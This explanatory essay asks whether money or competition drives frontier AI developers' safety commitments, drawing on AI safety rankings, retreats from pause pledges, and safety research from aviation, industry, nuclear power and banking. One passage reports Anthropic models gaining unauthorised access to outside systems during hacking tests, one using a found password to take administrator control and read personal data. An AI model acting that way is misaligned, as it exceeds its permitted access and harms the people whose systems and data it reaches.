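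A lack of money doesn't fully explain weak commitments, though. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework of their own, and writing one costs very little. Differences in law probably matter. California requires frameworks only from large developers, and the institute thinks Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation. The founders' aims matter too. Anthropic's founders worried about catastrophic risk before they started the company, whereas the index describes Mistral's leaders as consistently playing it down. Nine companies are too few to separate these influences from the effect of money.

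The index also partly measures openness. The reviewers relied on public documents and a survey, which xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return. A company that tested its models thoroughly but didn't disclose the testing would look careless. Returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

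Leaving out the grades for information sharing hardly changes the order, since only Z.ai and Alibaba swap places. But secrecy also lowers grades in other areas. The grades for current harms depend more on safety test results and known incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- there, ahead of Meta with a D- and xAI with an F. Better funding seems to help less in the area most closely tied to measured results.

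Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because customers can add their own safeguards. A different panel might have given Mistral a better grade, though it would probably still have put Anthropic ahead of xAI.

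### A second ranking

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The order matches the index except that Meta and Google DeepMind trade places, which the researchers attribute to Google's vaguer wording. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. The two rankings aren't fully independent, because the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its own assessment of frameworks.

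The other seven companies' scores are better evidence about the effect of money. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest spenders on data centres, each got 18%, and Nvidia got 16%. Cohere, a much smaller developer, came last with 8%. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. So wealth is compatible with a wide range of scores here too, although Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia may have written less because they don't train the most dangerous models.

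Companies outside the five frontier developers got the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, developers might weaken their promises as they get closer to the dangers those promises cover.

### Four retreats from pausing

The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

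| Developer and revision | Earlier position | Later position | Funding at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Develop a model further only if its risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | Halt at the "critical" level, but possibly relax safeguards if rivals lack them | SoftBank agreed two weeks earlier to lead a round of up to $40 billion |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards aren't ready | Weigh how much risk a model adds to what rivals have already released | No outside round |
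| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Don't train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Keep current safeguards, and recommend stronger ones for the whole industry | A round that month valued it at $380 billion |
| Meta, 7 April 2026 | Stop developing a model that reaches "critical" risk | Let senior executives decide whether to require more tests or safeguards, or approve the model | No outside round |

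In September 2023, Anthropic pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

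At first, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024, according to GovAI, it could also do so if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the rules, accepts that the company had given people the impression of a binding promise. One commenter on his post recalls Anthropic staff telling him more than a dozen times that the promise was binding.

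Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep the safeguards it already has, whatever its rivals do. It will adopt much stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. One such safeguard was protecting models from the world's most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers impossible at present. Funding wasn't among the reasons. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

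Before OpenAI relaxes a safeguard because of a rival, it must say so publicly and judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. Its framework also still includes a halt to development at the highest level of danger, so OpenAI retreated less than Anthropic did.

Google DeepMind made its safety framework vaguer in several places. Stelling and colleagues found that it had removed the example of AI doubling the pace of research from one threshold and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". It had also weakened its promise to update its safety arguments, changing "will" to "may". They found no clear justification for these changes.

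xAI loosened its framework too. Between February and August 2025 it withdrew a firm commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards, and it removed specific danger thresholds that had been in its draft. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

### Money, rivals or changed beliefs

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their frameworks within weeks of a large funding round, but this is only weak evidence that investors caused the retreat, because these companies raise money so often. Anthropic raised large sums in September 2025 and in February, May and November 2026, and about two-fifths of the days between the first and last of these rounds fell within a month of one. Google and Meta weakened their pledges without needing a funding round.

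Competition fits all four cases better. The companies have different sources of money but many of the same rivals, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wrote competitors' behaviour into their policies. But this explanation also suits the companies, since blaming a reckless rival sounds better than blaming investors. Competition and financial pressure also overlap. Anthropic argues that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It would also lose customers, which is a greater threat when it has a larger computing bill to pay.

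Anthropic had evidence for changing its beliefs about testing. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial didn't clearly show that the risk was high, and more powerful models came out before such studies ended. This uncertainty is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a much weaker reason to drop the pledge to pause, because a developer that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could just as reasonably wait longer.

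Another possibility is that developers weakened their pledges because they would soon have had to act on them. A promise to pause required almost nothing of Anthropic in 2023, when the dangerous abilities were years away. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own. Two weeks later it dropped this obligation and kept only a higher threshold for AI research, though its new risk reports may cover some of the same ground. xAI's removal of thresholds that Grok 4 had passed looks similar. Any developer might be tempted to weaken a pledge in this position, but one with a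 large computing bill has more to lose by keeping it.

A weaker pledge doesn't always lead to less caution. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models, although it had dropped its pledge to pause. The announcement came amid mounting criticism from people who work on AI safety (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors weren't its only audience. Anthropic has also strengthened some commitments. In April it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, a month before it announced its $65 billion funding round.

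The index grades don't follow spending closely either. Between the winter and summer editions, Anthropic stayed at C+ while its revenue and computing bills rose sharply. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. The comparison is rough because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and xAI stopped answering the survey.

Better data could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could score every version of every framework by the same method, then compare the scores with each developer's lead over its nearest rival and its cash relative to the next year's bills. If competition is the main cause, Google would weaken its commitments when its lead shrinks, just as Anthropic does. If funding is the main cause, commitments would weaken mostly at companies short of cash. Dated results from tests of dangerous abilities would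 show whether developers tend to move a threshold just before a model reaches it. Policy drafts and investors' private agreements would be even more useful, especially if an agreement tied money to a release date.

Anthropic may soon provide another case. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by that date. Anthropic has so much cash in reserve that it can't easily blame a weak policy on a shortage of money, though its new public shareholders might still influence the policy. If it makes every expensive precaution depend on what other developers do, that would be further evidence that rivals affect safety commitments more than funding does.

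## Financial strain and accidents in airlines, factories and oil drilling

Nine AI developers are too few to show whether money makes companies more careful. Airlines and factories have accidents every year, and economists who compared their safety records with their accounts found that firms short of money are mostly less safe, by a modest amount. But firms with plenty of money also take more risks when time is valuable or when they are close to missing a profit target.

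### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. The study compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax) in the previous year. It used the previous year's margin to avoid mistaking the effect of a crash on profits for the effect of low profits on safety. It also adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in safety over time.

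An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher could expect about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average rate for the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. If profits made no difference, an estimate this far from zero would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years, so it probably doesn't just reflect some managers being better at both profit and safety. Evans's study of 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987, which Rose cites, gave a nearly identical estimate.

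Most of the effect came from the smaller airlines. The table shows the differences associated with a margin one percentage point higher. "Incidents" are hazards that didn't end in serious injury or damage, such as near misses. The ranges cover results from different versions of the model.

| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.0–2.8% fewer | 4.1–8.4% fewer |
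| Medium | 0.4–1.8% fewer | 1.9–2.7% fewer |
| Large | Between 0.7% fewer and 0.2% more | 0.7–1.4% more |

The accident figures are too imprecise to rule out that the effect is the same at airlines of every size. The incident figures do rule it out, but they depend on what airlines choose to report. A careful airline may report more of its near misses than a careless one, which would make the careful airline look less safe.

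Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspects them more closely and leaves them less room to cut safety. Large AI developers can also borrow more easily, but no regulator inspects them the way the FAA inspects airlines. If large airlines stayed safe in bad years because of inspection, being large wouldn't give an AI developer the same protection.

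In a later study, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's profits were above or below its goal. An airline close to its goal may be tempted to save a little on maintenance or training to reach it, while one that has missed by a lot has no such reason. Madsen doubts that anyone makes this choice consciously, and his data on profits and accidents can't show what managers cut. Rose's model couldn't have detected this pattern because it allows the effect to run in only one direction.

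### Debt, forecasts and injuries at work

Factories and shops have far more accidents than airlines. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used the US government's annual survey of workplace injuries. They found that injury rates rise with a company's debt and after an unexpected loss of cash, and fall after an unexpected gain. The cash results make it less likely that bad management explains both the debts and the injuries.

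Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety, in *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, that companies with cash problems often pay their lenders at the expense of "softer claims", whose value is hard to measure or arrives much later. Safety research at an AI developer fits this description well. The study also found that companies lose a good deal of value as injuries rise, so shareholders would often have gained from the safety spending their company cut. Its main weakness as evidence about AI is that it covers injuries to a company's own workers. Employers pay for some of these injuries and hear about them quickly.

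Lenders can add to the strain. Loan agreements usually contain conditions, called covenants, and a borrower that breaks one gives its lenders more say over how it runs its business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that pressure from lenders after a breach made workplaces less safe, and attributed this to cost-cutting, which can reduce safety without lenders asking for that. Anthropic's obligations could put it in a similar position if its growth failed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, bring forward the repayment of debt and endanger the company's access to computing.

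Research on profit forecasts is more relevant to a developer with money in the bank. Stock market analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company that misses one can lose a lot of value. Accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel give the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent a share (*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

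*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) matched 35,350 yearly injury records from individual workplaces, covering 2002 to 2011, with the profits of the 868 companies that owned them. Injury rates were 5–15% higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* gives the rates as one worker in 24 injured at the first group and one in 27 at the second. The companies with more injuries had also given their staff more work and made unusual cuts to spending that managers can easily postpone.

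A rush of orders could explain part of this, because it would bring profits up to the forecast and also raise injuries. But Madsen found a similar pattern among airlines, and in both cases the companies that fell well short of their targets were safer than those that barely met them. If AI developers behave the same way, the times to watch Anthropic include the end of a quarter in which one more product launch would bring its profits up to the forecast, as well as periods when it is losing money. Outside testing and computing for safety research are as easy to postpone as training courses in a factory. The founders' votes protect them from dismissal, but they and their staff own shares and would still lose money if the price fell.

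Accidents can also rise when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that individual mines can do little to change. When the price of a mine's metal rose, the mine had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. When its cash flow rose but the price of its metal didn't, injuries fell. A higher price helped mines afford safety, but it also made each hour of lost production more expensive, and the second effect was usually stronger.

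Anthropic's year has looked more like a rise in prices than a windfall, because each week of delay now loses the company far more sales. It can afford to wait, but the evidence from mines suggests that it may still hurry.

### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven workers died and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped. The main public account is *Deep Water* (2011), the report of a national commission President Obama appointed to investigate.

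BP rented the rig from Transocean for about $500,000 a day, and crews and services roughly doubled the cost. The well was almost six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget, though its daily cost was far below the tens of millions of dollars a day that Anthropic's research chips cost. The crew had finished drilling and was sealing the well so that BP could return later to produce oil.

Sealing the well required pumping cement around a steel pipe at the bottom. Devices called centralizers hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that the cement spreads evenly. Halliburton, the cement contractor, calculated that the job needed 21 of them, and BP had six. A BP engineer had 15 more flown to the rig, but the well's manager objected that they were the wrong kind and would take ten hours to install. BP went ahead with six. It then sent home the technicians who could have checked the finished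 cement. When a pressure test suggested that the well was still leaking, the people on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on.

The commission listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk, most of which saved time. It didn't establish that anyone had knowingly traded safety for money, and it wasn't sure that more centralizers would have prevented the blowout. It blamed management because none of the nine decisions seemed to have gone through a systematic risk analysis.

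At $1 million a day, the ten hours needed to install the centralizers would have cost about $420,000. The disaster eventually cost BP more than $65 billion, so installing them would have been worth the money if it had lowered the chance of such a disaster by just one in 155,000. BP could easily have paid, since it made about $17 billion in 2009. The whole overrun on the well came to roughly 30 hours of profit.

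Macondo is a single case that investigators studied because it ended badly, so it can't show that rich companies are generally careless. But it is a serious problem for the argument that large developers will be careful because they can afford to be and have so much to lose. Both were true of BP. The people deciding whether to wait were working to the schedule and budget of one well, and they didn't believe they were risking the company. A research team at Google DeepMind could be in the same position if it had a launch date and a fixed allocation of chips, however much money Google had. Wealth helps only if the people making the decisions are allowed to spend it on waiting and recognise when they should.

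### Harm greater than a company can pay for

BP survived to pay for the damage. The owners of a smaller company might have avoided paying for most of it, because under limited liability shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages that a court might award against it. Its owners have too little reason to prevent very large harms, because other people bear the losses that the company can't cover.

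A driller worth $2 million might have a 1% chance each year of a spill that would do $20 million of damage. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $20,000 because they can lose no more than the company is worth. Equipment that removed the risk for $50,000 a year would benefit society as a whole but cost the owners more than it saved them. If the law made the driller insure against the full $20 million, a fair premium would be $200,000 a year. The owners would then gain by buying the equipment, provided the insurer noticed and lowered the premium.

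A Texas law passed in 2001 required oil and gas companies to post bonds or otherwise insure against damage they might be unable to pay for. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to compare companies before and after the requirement applied to them. Small companies did much less environmental damage afterwards and produced less oil and gas. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of that production, and some high-cost production stopped altogether. An earlier version of the paper estimated that about 6% of producers left the industry straight away, most of them small and many with poor records.

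Higher costs made the Texas drilling industry more careful by changing which companies stayed in it. But the increase depended on how risky a company was, because insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. A careless AI developer pays the same price for a chip as a careful one. More expensive computing therefore drives out developers that can't raise money, whether or not they are careful, and the Texas result is no reason to expect the careless ones to leave first.

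Higher costs might also help by leaving only companies whose owners have a great deal to lose. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance in a given year of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected damage of $100 billion. If the company is worth $10 billion, its owners' expected loss is $100 million. If it is worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, their expected loss is $17.5 billion. That is a much stronger incentive, but the owners would still lose money on a $30 billion precaution that would be a very good investment for the world.

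The victims would get less than the owners lost, because most of the company's market value would disappear in the disaster. If Anthropic still had $200 billion in cash, it could pay for 2% of the damage, but the companies that supply its computing would also have claims on that money. A developer that pays for growth with long leases and loans instead of shares adds to its debts without giving its owners more to lose.

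### The uninsurable catastrophe

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It adds that one insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover catastrophic losses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list remote dangers partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But it suggests that a rule like the one in Texas couldn't simply require full insurance.

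Insurance can fall short even for losses well below a catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company has also promised to cover certain losses for some customers without limit. EconoFact, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI couldn't buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits over new AI risks. Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That would help pay victims, but there would be no outside insurer to charge a careless company more.

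Insurers are reluctant partly because they lack reliable data, according to EconoFact. Semafor compares their position with the early years of insurance against hacking, when insurers had little past data and lost heavily. They later raised premiums, narrowed their coverage and built better models. Start-ups already offer AI insurance, according to Trout, who works for one of them, and it may develop in the same way for ordinary losses. But insurers can't learn about catastrophes as they learned about hacking, from a steady supply of attacks.

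AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the American government ask insurers to estimate the losses from imagined AI catastrophes. The government already does this for terrorism, with scenarios such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port. The estimates would give a better idea of how much money victims might need, but not of how likely a catastrophe was or which developer was most likely to cause one. Insurers would need to know both to reward caution.

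Without that knowledge, compulsory insurance could favor wealthier developers. If a law required every frontier developer to guarantee $10 billion of damages, Anthropic could put up the money from its reserves and a small newcomer couldn't, even if the newcomer was more careful. A cheaper reform would be to make companies describe the dangers to other people as fully as they describe the dangers to shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues for a second prospectus that would do this.

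### Counting accidents

Studies like these need many accidents. Rose had 726 yearly records, averaging about 1.35 accidents each, or nearly 1,000 in total, and still found an effect only just distinguishable from chance. Five frontier developers would produce only 50 yearly records in a decade. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be a 60% chance of seeing none in that decade. If the risk were twice as high, the chance would still be 36%. We could therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about whether the industry was safe, and even less about whether poorer developers were less safe than richer ones.

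AI developers do have smaller accidents. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator control, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. If developers reported all such incidents in the same way, researchers could compare them with each company's finances. At present a developer that looks harder for incidents and discloses more of them will seem more dangerous, as a careful airline might have in the 1980s.

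A good record on small accidents can also mislead. On the day of the blowout, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. Falls and crushed fingers have different causes from a blowout, so a crew can prevent them without preventing a blowout. An AI developer could likewise become very good at stopping its models from insulting customers while learning little about controlling a model that hides what it is doing. Past records also become less useful when new models arrive. Mills quotes Anthropic's warning that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

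We therefore can't use the size of the effects in airlines and factories to estimate how much financial strain would add to the risk of an AI catastrophe. The behaviour behind those effects is more likely to recur at AI developers, which also have budgets that managers can cut quietly and deadlines that make waiting expensive. If developers recorded how many days and how much computing they spent testing each model, researchers could check, without waiting for an accident, whether testing shrank when cash ran low, when demand jumped, or in the last weeks of a quarter.

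## Competition, ownership and risk in nuclear power and banking

A company with plenty of cash may still take risks if rivals are close behind or if its owners aren't liable for all the losses. Nuclear power and banking are useful for studying these effects because both need a lot of capital and can do more harm than their owners could pay for. American reactors don't seem to have become less safe when companies that compete on price bought them from regulated utilities. Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks riskier, but banks do seem to have taken more risk after they limited their owners' liability or listed on the stock market.

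### Reactors under competitive owners

Until the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities, and regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Then many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

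Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing reactors that were sold with reactors that weren't. If unsafe events had fallen by four a year at the sold reactors and by two at the others, for example, the estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of two a year. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology. After the sales, most of which happened around 2001, the sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious penalties from the regulator, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

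The new owners also ran the reactors more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, whom Hausman cites, found that the sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The increase was about 5% of all American reactors' output in 2009, and most of it came from fewer and shorter outages.

Hausman thinks safety and output improved for the same reason. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so shutting it down for a day loses that day's revenue and saves little. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If each one sells for $30 more than it costs to produce, a 30-day shutdown costs the owner $21.6 million, plus repairs. Maintenance that costs $2 million a year would pay for itself by preventing one such shutdown every ten years. A regulated utility had less reason to pay for such maintenance, because its prices were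 tied to its costs.

Hausman points out that this incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, the owner might make more money by running a faulty reactor than by stopping to fix it. An owner who expects to close a plant soon also has less future profit to protect. The study measures fairly small events, which may not track the risk of a meltdown.

The improvement itself is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman has published a reply, but the sales better support the claim that competition needn't reduce safety than the claim that it improves safety. International comparisons also suggest that ownership isn't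 the only factor. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, finds that American reactors are much more reliable than those in other rich countries, including some that opened their electricity markets earlier.

A frontier model already on sale resembles a running reactor. If an accident forced the developer to withdraw it, the developer would lose the sales and still owe rent on its chips, so it has a good financial reason to prevent such accidents. But a model still in testing earns nothing while the developer is paying for its chips, which is a financial reason to release it sooner. The reactors in Hausman's study were already licensed and had been running for years, and their owners gained nothing by being the first to generate electricity. The nuclear regulator could also order reactors to shut down, whereas the American state laws on frontier AI rely mainly on reports, audits and fines.

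### How nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, visit each plant and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its grade.

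*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, is the main account of how this worked and draws on well over one hundred interviews. Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. His evidence on how the operators put pressure on each other is persuasive, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also became stricter after the accident.

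Nuclear operators cared about each other's plants mainly because a second serious accident anywhere might have closed them all, and the book's title refers to this shared risk. The public and the government didn't distinguish much between one company's reactor and another's, so a well-run utility could lose its whole investment through another company's mistake.

A federal regulator, the NRC, also backed the operators' self-policing. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. While the plant was idle, INPO took its complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. The free-market research institute AIER (2026) argues that federal standards have made reactors needlessly expensive, and it favours market alternatives.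 Peach Bottom suggests that private policing works much better when the government can stop a company that ignores it.

Insurance gave operators a more direct stake in each other's safety. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident. In the 1980s private insurers covered the first $160 million of damage to the public, and a charge on every reactor owner would have supplied about $500 million more. Each owner could therefore expect to pay for an accident at someone else's plant. Utilities also insured their property through a company they owned jointly, which took INPO's assessments into account.

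Frontier developers share some of these interests. A catastrophe caused by one developer would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But a smaller accident might send customers to a rival, which couldn't happen to a utility with a regional monopoly. Utilities risked little by letting each other's engineers see their weaknesses, because they mostly didn't compete when they founded INPO. AI developers guard their methods closely, so they would probably accept independent evaluators more readily than inspectors from a rival.

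Frontier developers don't have to pay for each other's accidents either. If a law required each of five developers to contribute $10 billion after a disaster at any of them, all five would have a reason to find out which was the most careless. The pool would cover only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe, but it could still encourage them to inspect each other.

### What a bank's licence is worth

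American deposit insurance, which repays savers when a bank fails, worked well for most of its first fifty years and then ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. The timing was puzzling because the insurance had always encouraged banks to take risks. Banks paid the same rate however much risk they took, and the insurer bore much of the loss if a risky bet failed.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that banks had limited their risk-taking because their licences, known as charters, were valuable. Limited competition let a bank earn good profits for as long as it survived. As competition increased, charters lost value, and owners had less to lose by taking risks.

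Suppose a bank can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $30 million or going bankrupt, and its owners have nothing at stake but the charter. If the charter is worth $100 million, the gamble loses them $35 million on average, so they refuse. If competition has cut the charter's value to $20 million, the gamble gains them $5 million on average, so they accept. Keeley tested this idea on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that risk rose as charters lost value.

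*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) reviewed the research that followed and called the evidence "mixed". It also showed that, in theory, less competition can make banks riskier. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans. Its borrowers then need higher returns to make a profit, so they choose riskier projects and default more often. *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) studied about 2,500 American banks and 2,600 banks in 134 developing countries, and found that banks in more competitive markets were less likely to fail.

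*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010) points out that lower interest rates also leave a bank with less income to absorb its losses. The bank may therefore be no safer even if its borrowers are. For example, suppose a bank has 100 loans of $1 million each. If it charges 10% interest and five borrowers default, repaying nothing, it earns $4.5 million after these losses. If it charges 7% and only four default, it earns $2.7 million.

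Competition can make a bank both more careful and more likely to fail. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which competition reduces profit margins, and banks may respond to the greater danger of failure by making safer loans. But the thinner margins raise the risk of failure by more than the safer loans reduce it. Competition could similarly leave a careful AI developer with so little money that it goes out of business.

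*The Fed Put and Bank Risk-Taking* (An, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence on when competition matters. It examines US Federal Reserve announcements that made large losses at a bank seem less likely. Banks responded by lending more to risky firms over the next three weeks, mainly in competitive credit markets and where bankers' pay depended on short-term results. This gives some support to Keeley's side, but doesn't establish whether a more concentrated banking system would be safer overall.

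Keeley's argument applies to AI more easily than Boyd and de Nicoló's does. Theirs depends on borrowers taking more risk when they pay higher interest rates, and there is no obvious reason why customers who pay more for an AI model would use it more dangerously. A developer as highly valued as Anthropic has something like a very valuable bank charter.

Unlike a bank, which could keep its charter by being patient, an AI developer may lose much of its value by waiting. If a three-month delay had a 10% chance of costing Anthropic half its $1.75 trillion value, the expected loss would be about $88 billion. To be worth it for the owners, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a company-destroying disaster by at least five percentage points. High value therefore encourages caution only if the developer's lead would survive the delay.

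### Why investment banks stopped being partnerships

Investment banks help companies raise money by selling their shares and bonds to investors. For much of the twentieth century, the big American investment banks were partnerships, and the partners who ran them were personally liable for the bank's debts, so they could lose their houses and savings if the bank lost more than it had. *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital* (Diao, Golubov and Pandes, 2026) recounts that when Bear Stearns planned to list its shares in 1985, an analyst regretted the change because partners were "putting their own money where their mouths are".

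*The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships* (Morrison and Wilhelm, 2008) explains why partnerships lasted in investment banking and why they disappeared. Much of an investment banker's skill was hard to write down, so junior staff had to learn it from senior partners. Partners couldn't easily sell their stakes, and the value of those stakes depended on the next generation, so partners had a reason to train their successors and protect the bank's reputation.

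The arrangement worked only while the partnership was fairly small, because a partner who trained a junior did all the work and shared the benefit with every other partner. A bank with 50 partners who each put in $2 million had $100 million of capital. To raise $1 billion the same way, it would have needed 500 partners, and a partner who trained a junior would have received a five-hundredth of the benefit instead of a fiftieth.

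Computers and new financial theory made this limit expensive, because they allowed banks to handle far more business but only with large investments. They also replaced some of the skills that juniors had learned from partners. *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships* (Chen, Morrison and colleagues, 2018) summarises the result as a choice between the better governance of a partnership and the efficiency of a larger firm. Banks went public when the gain in efficiency outweighed the loss in governance.

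The New York Stock Exchange banned its members from listing their own shares until 1970. That April, Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette went public despite the exchange's strong opposition, because it wanted capital that partners couldn't withdraw when they left. Others followed in waves, and Goldman Sachs was the last of the leading banks to list, in 1999. It had limited its partners' liability a few years earlier, after it lost heavily on bonds in 1994 and several partners withdrew their money.

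Banking's move away from partnerships is the closest precedent for the claim that capital needs can displace a careful form of ownership. Technology raised the amount of money a leading bank needed beyond what its partners, who were liable for its losses, could supply. The change didn't require partners to become greedier.

### How much more risk the banks took

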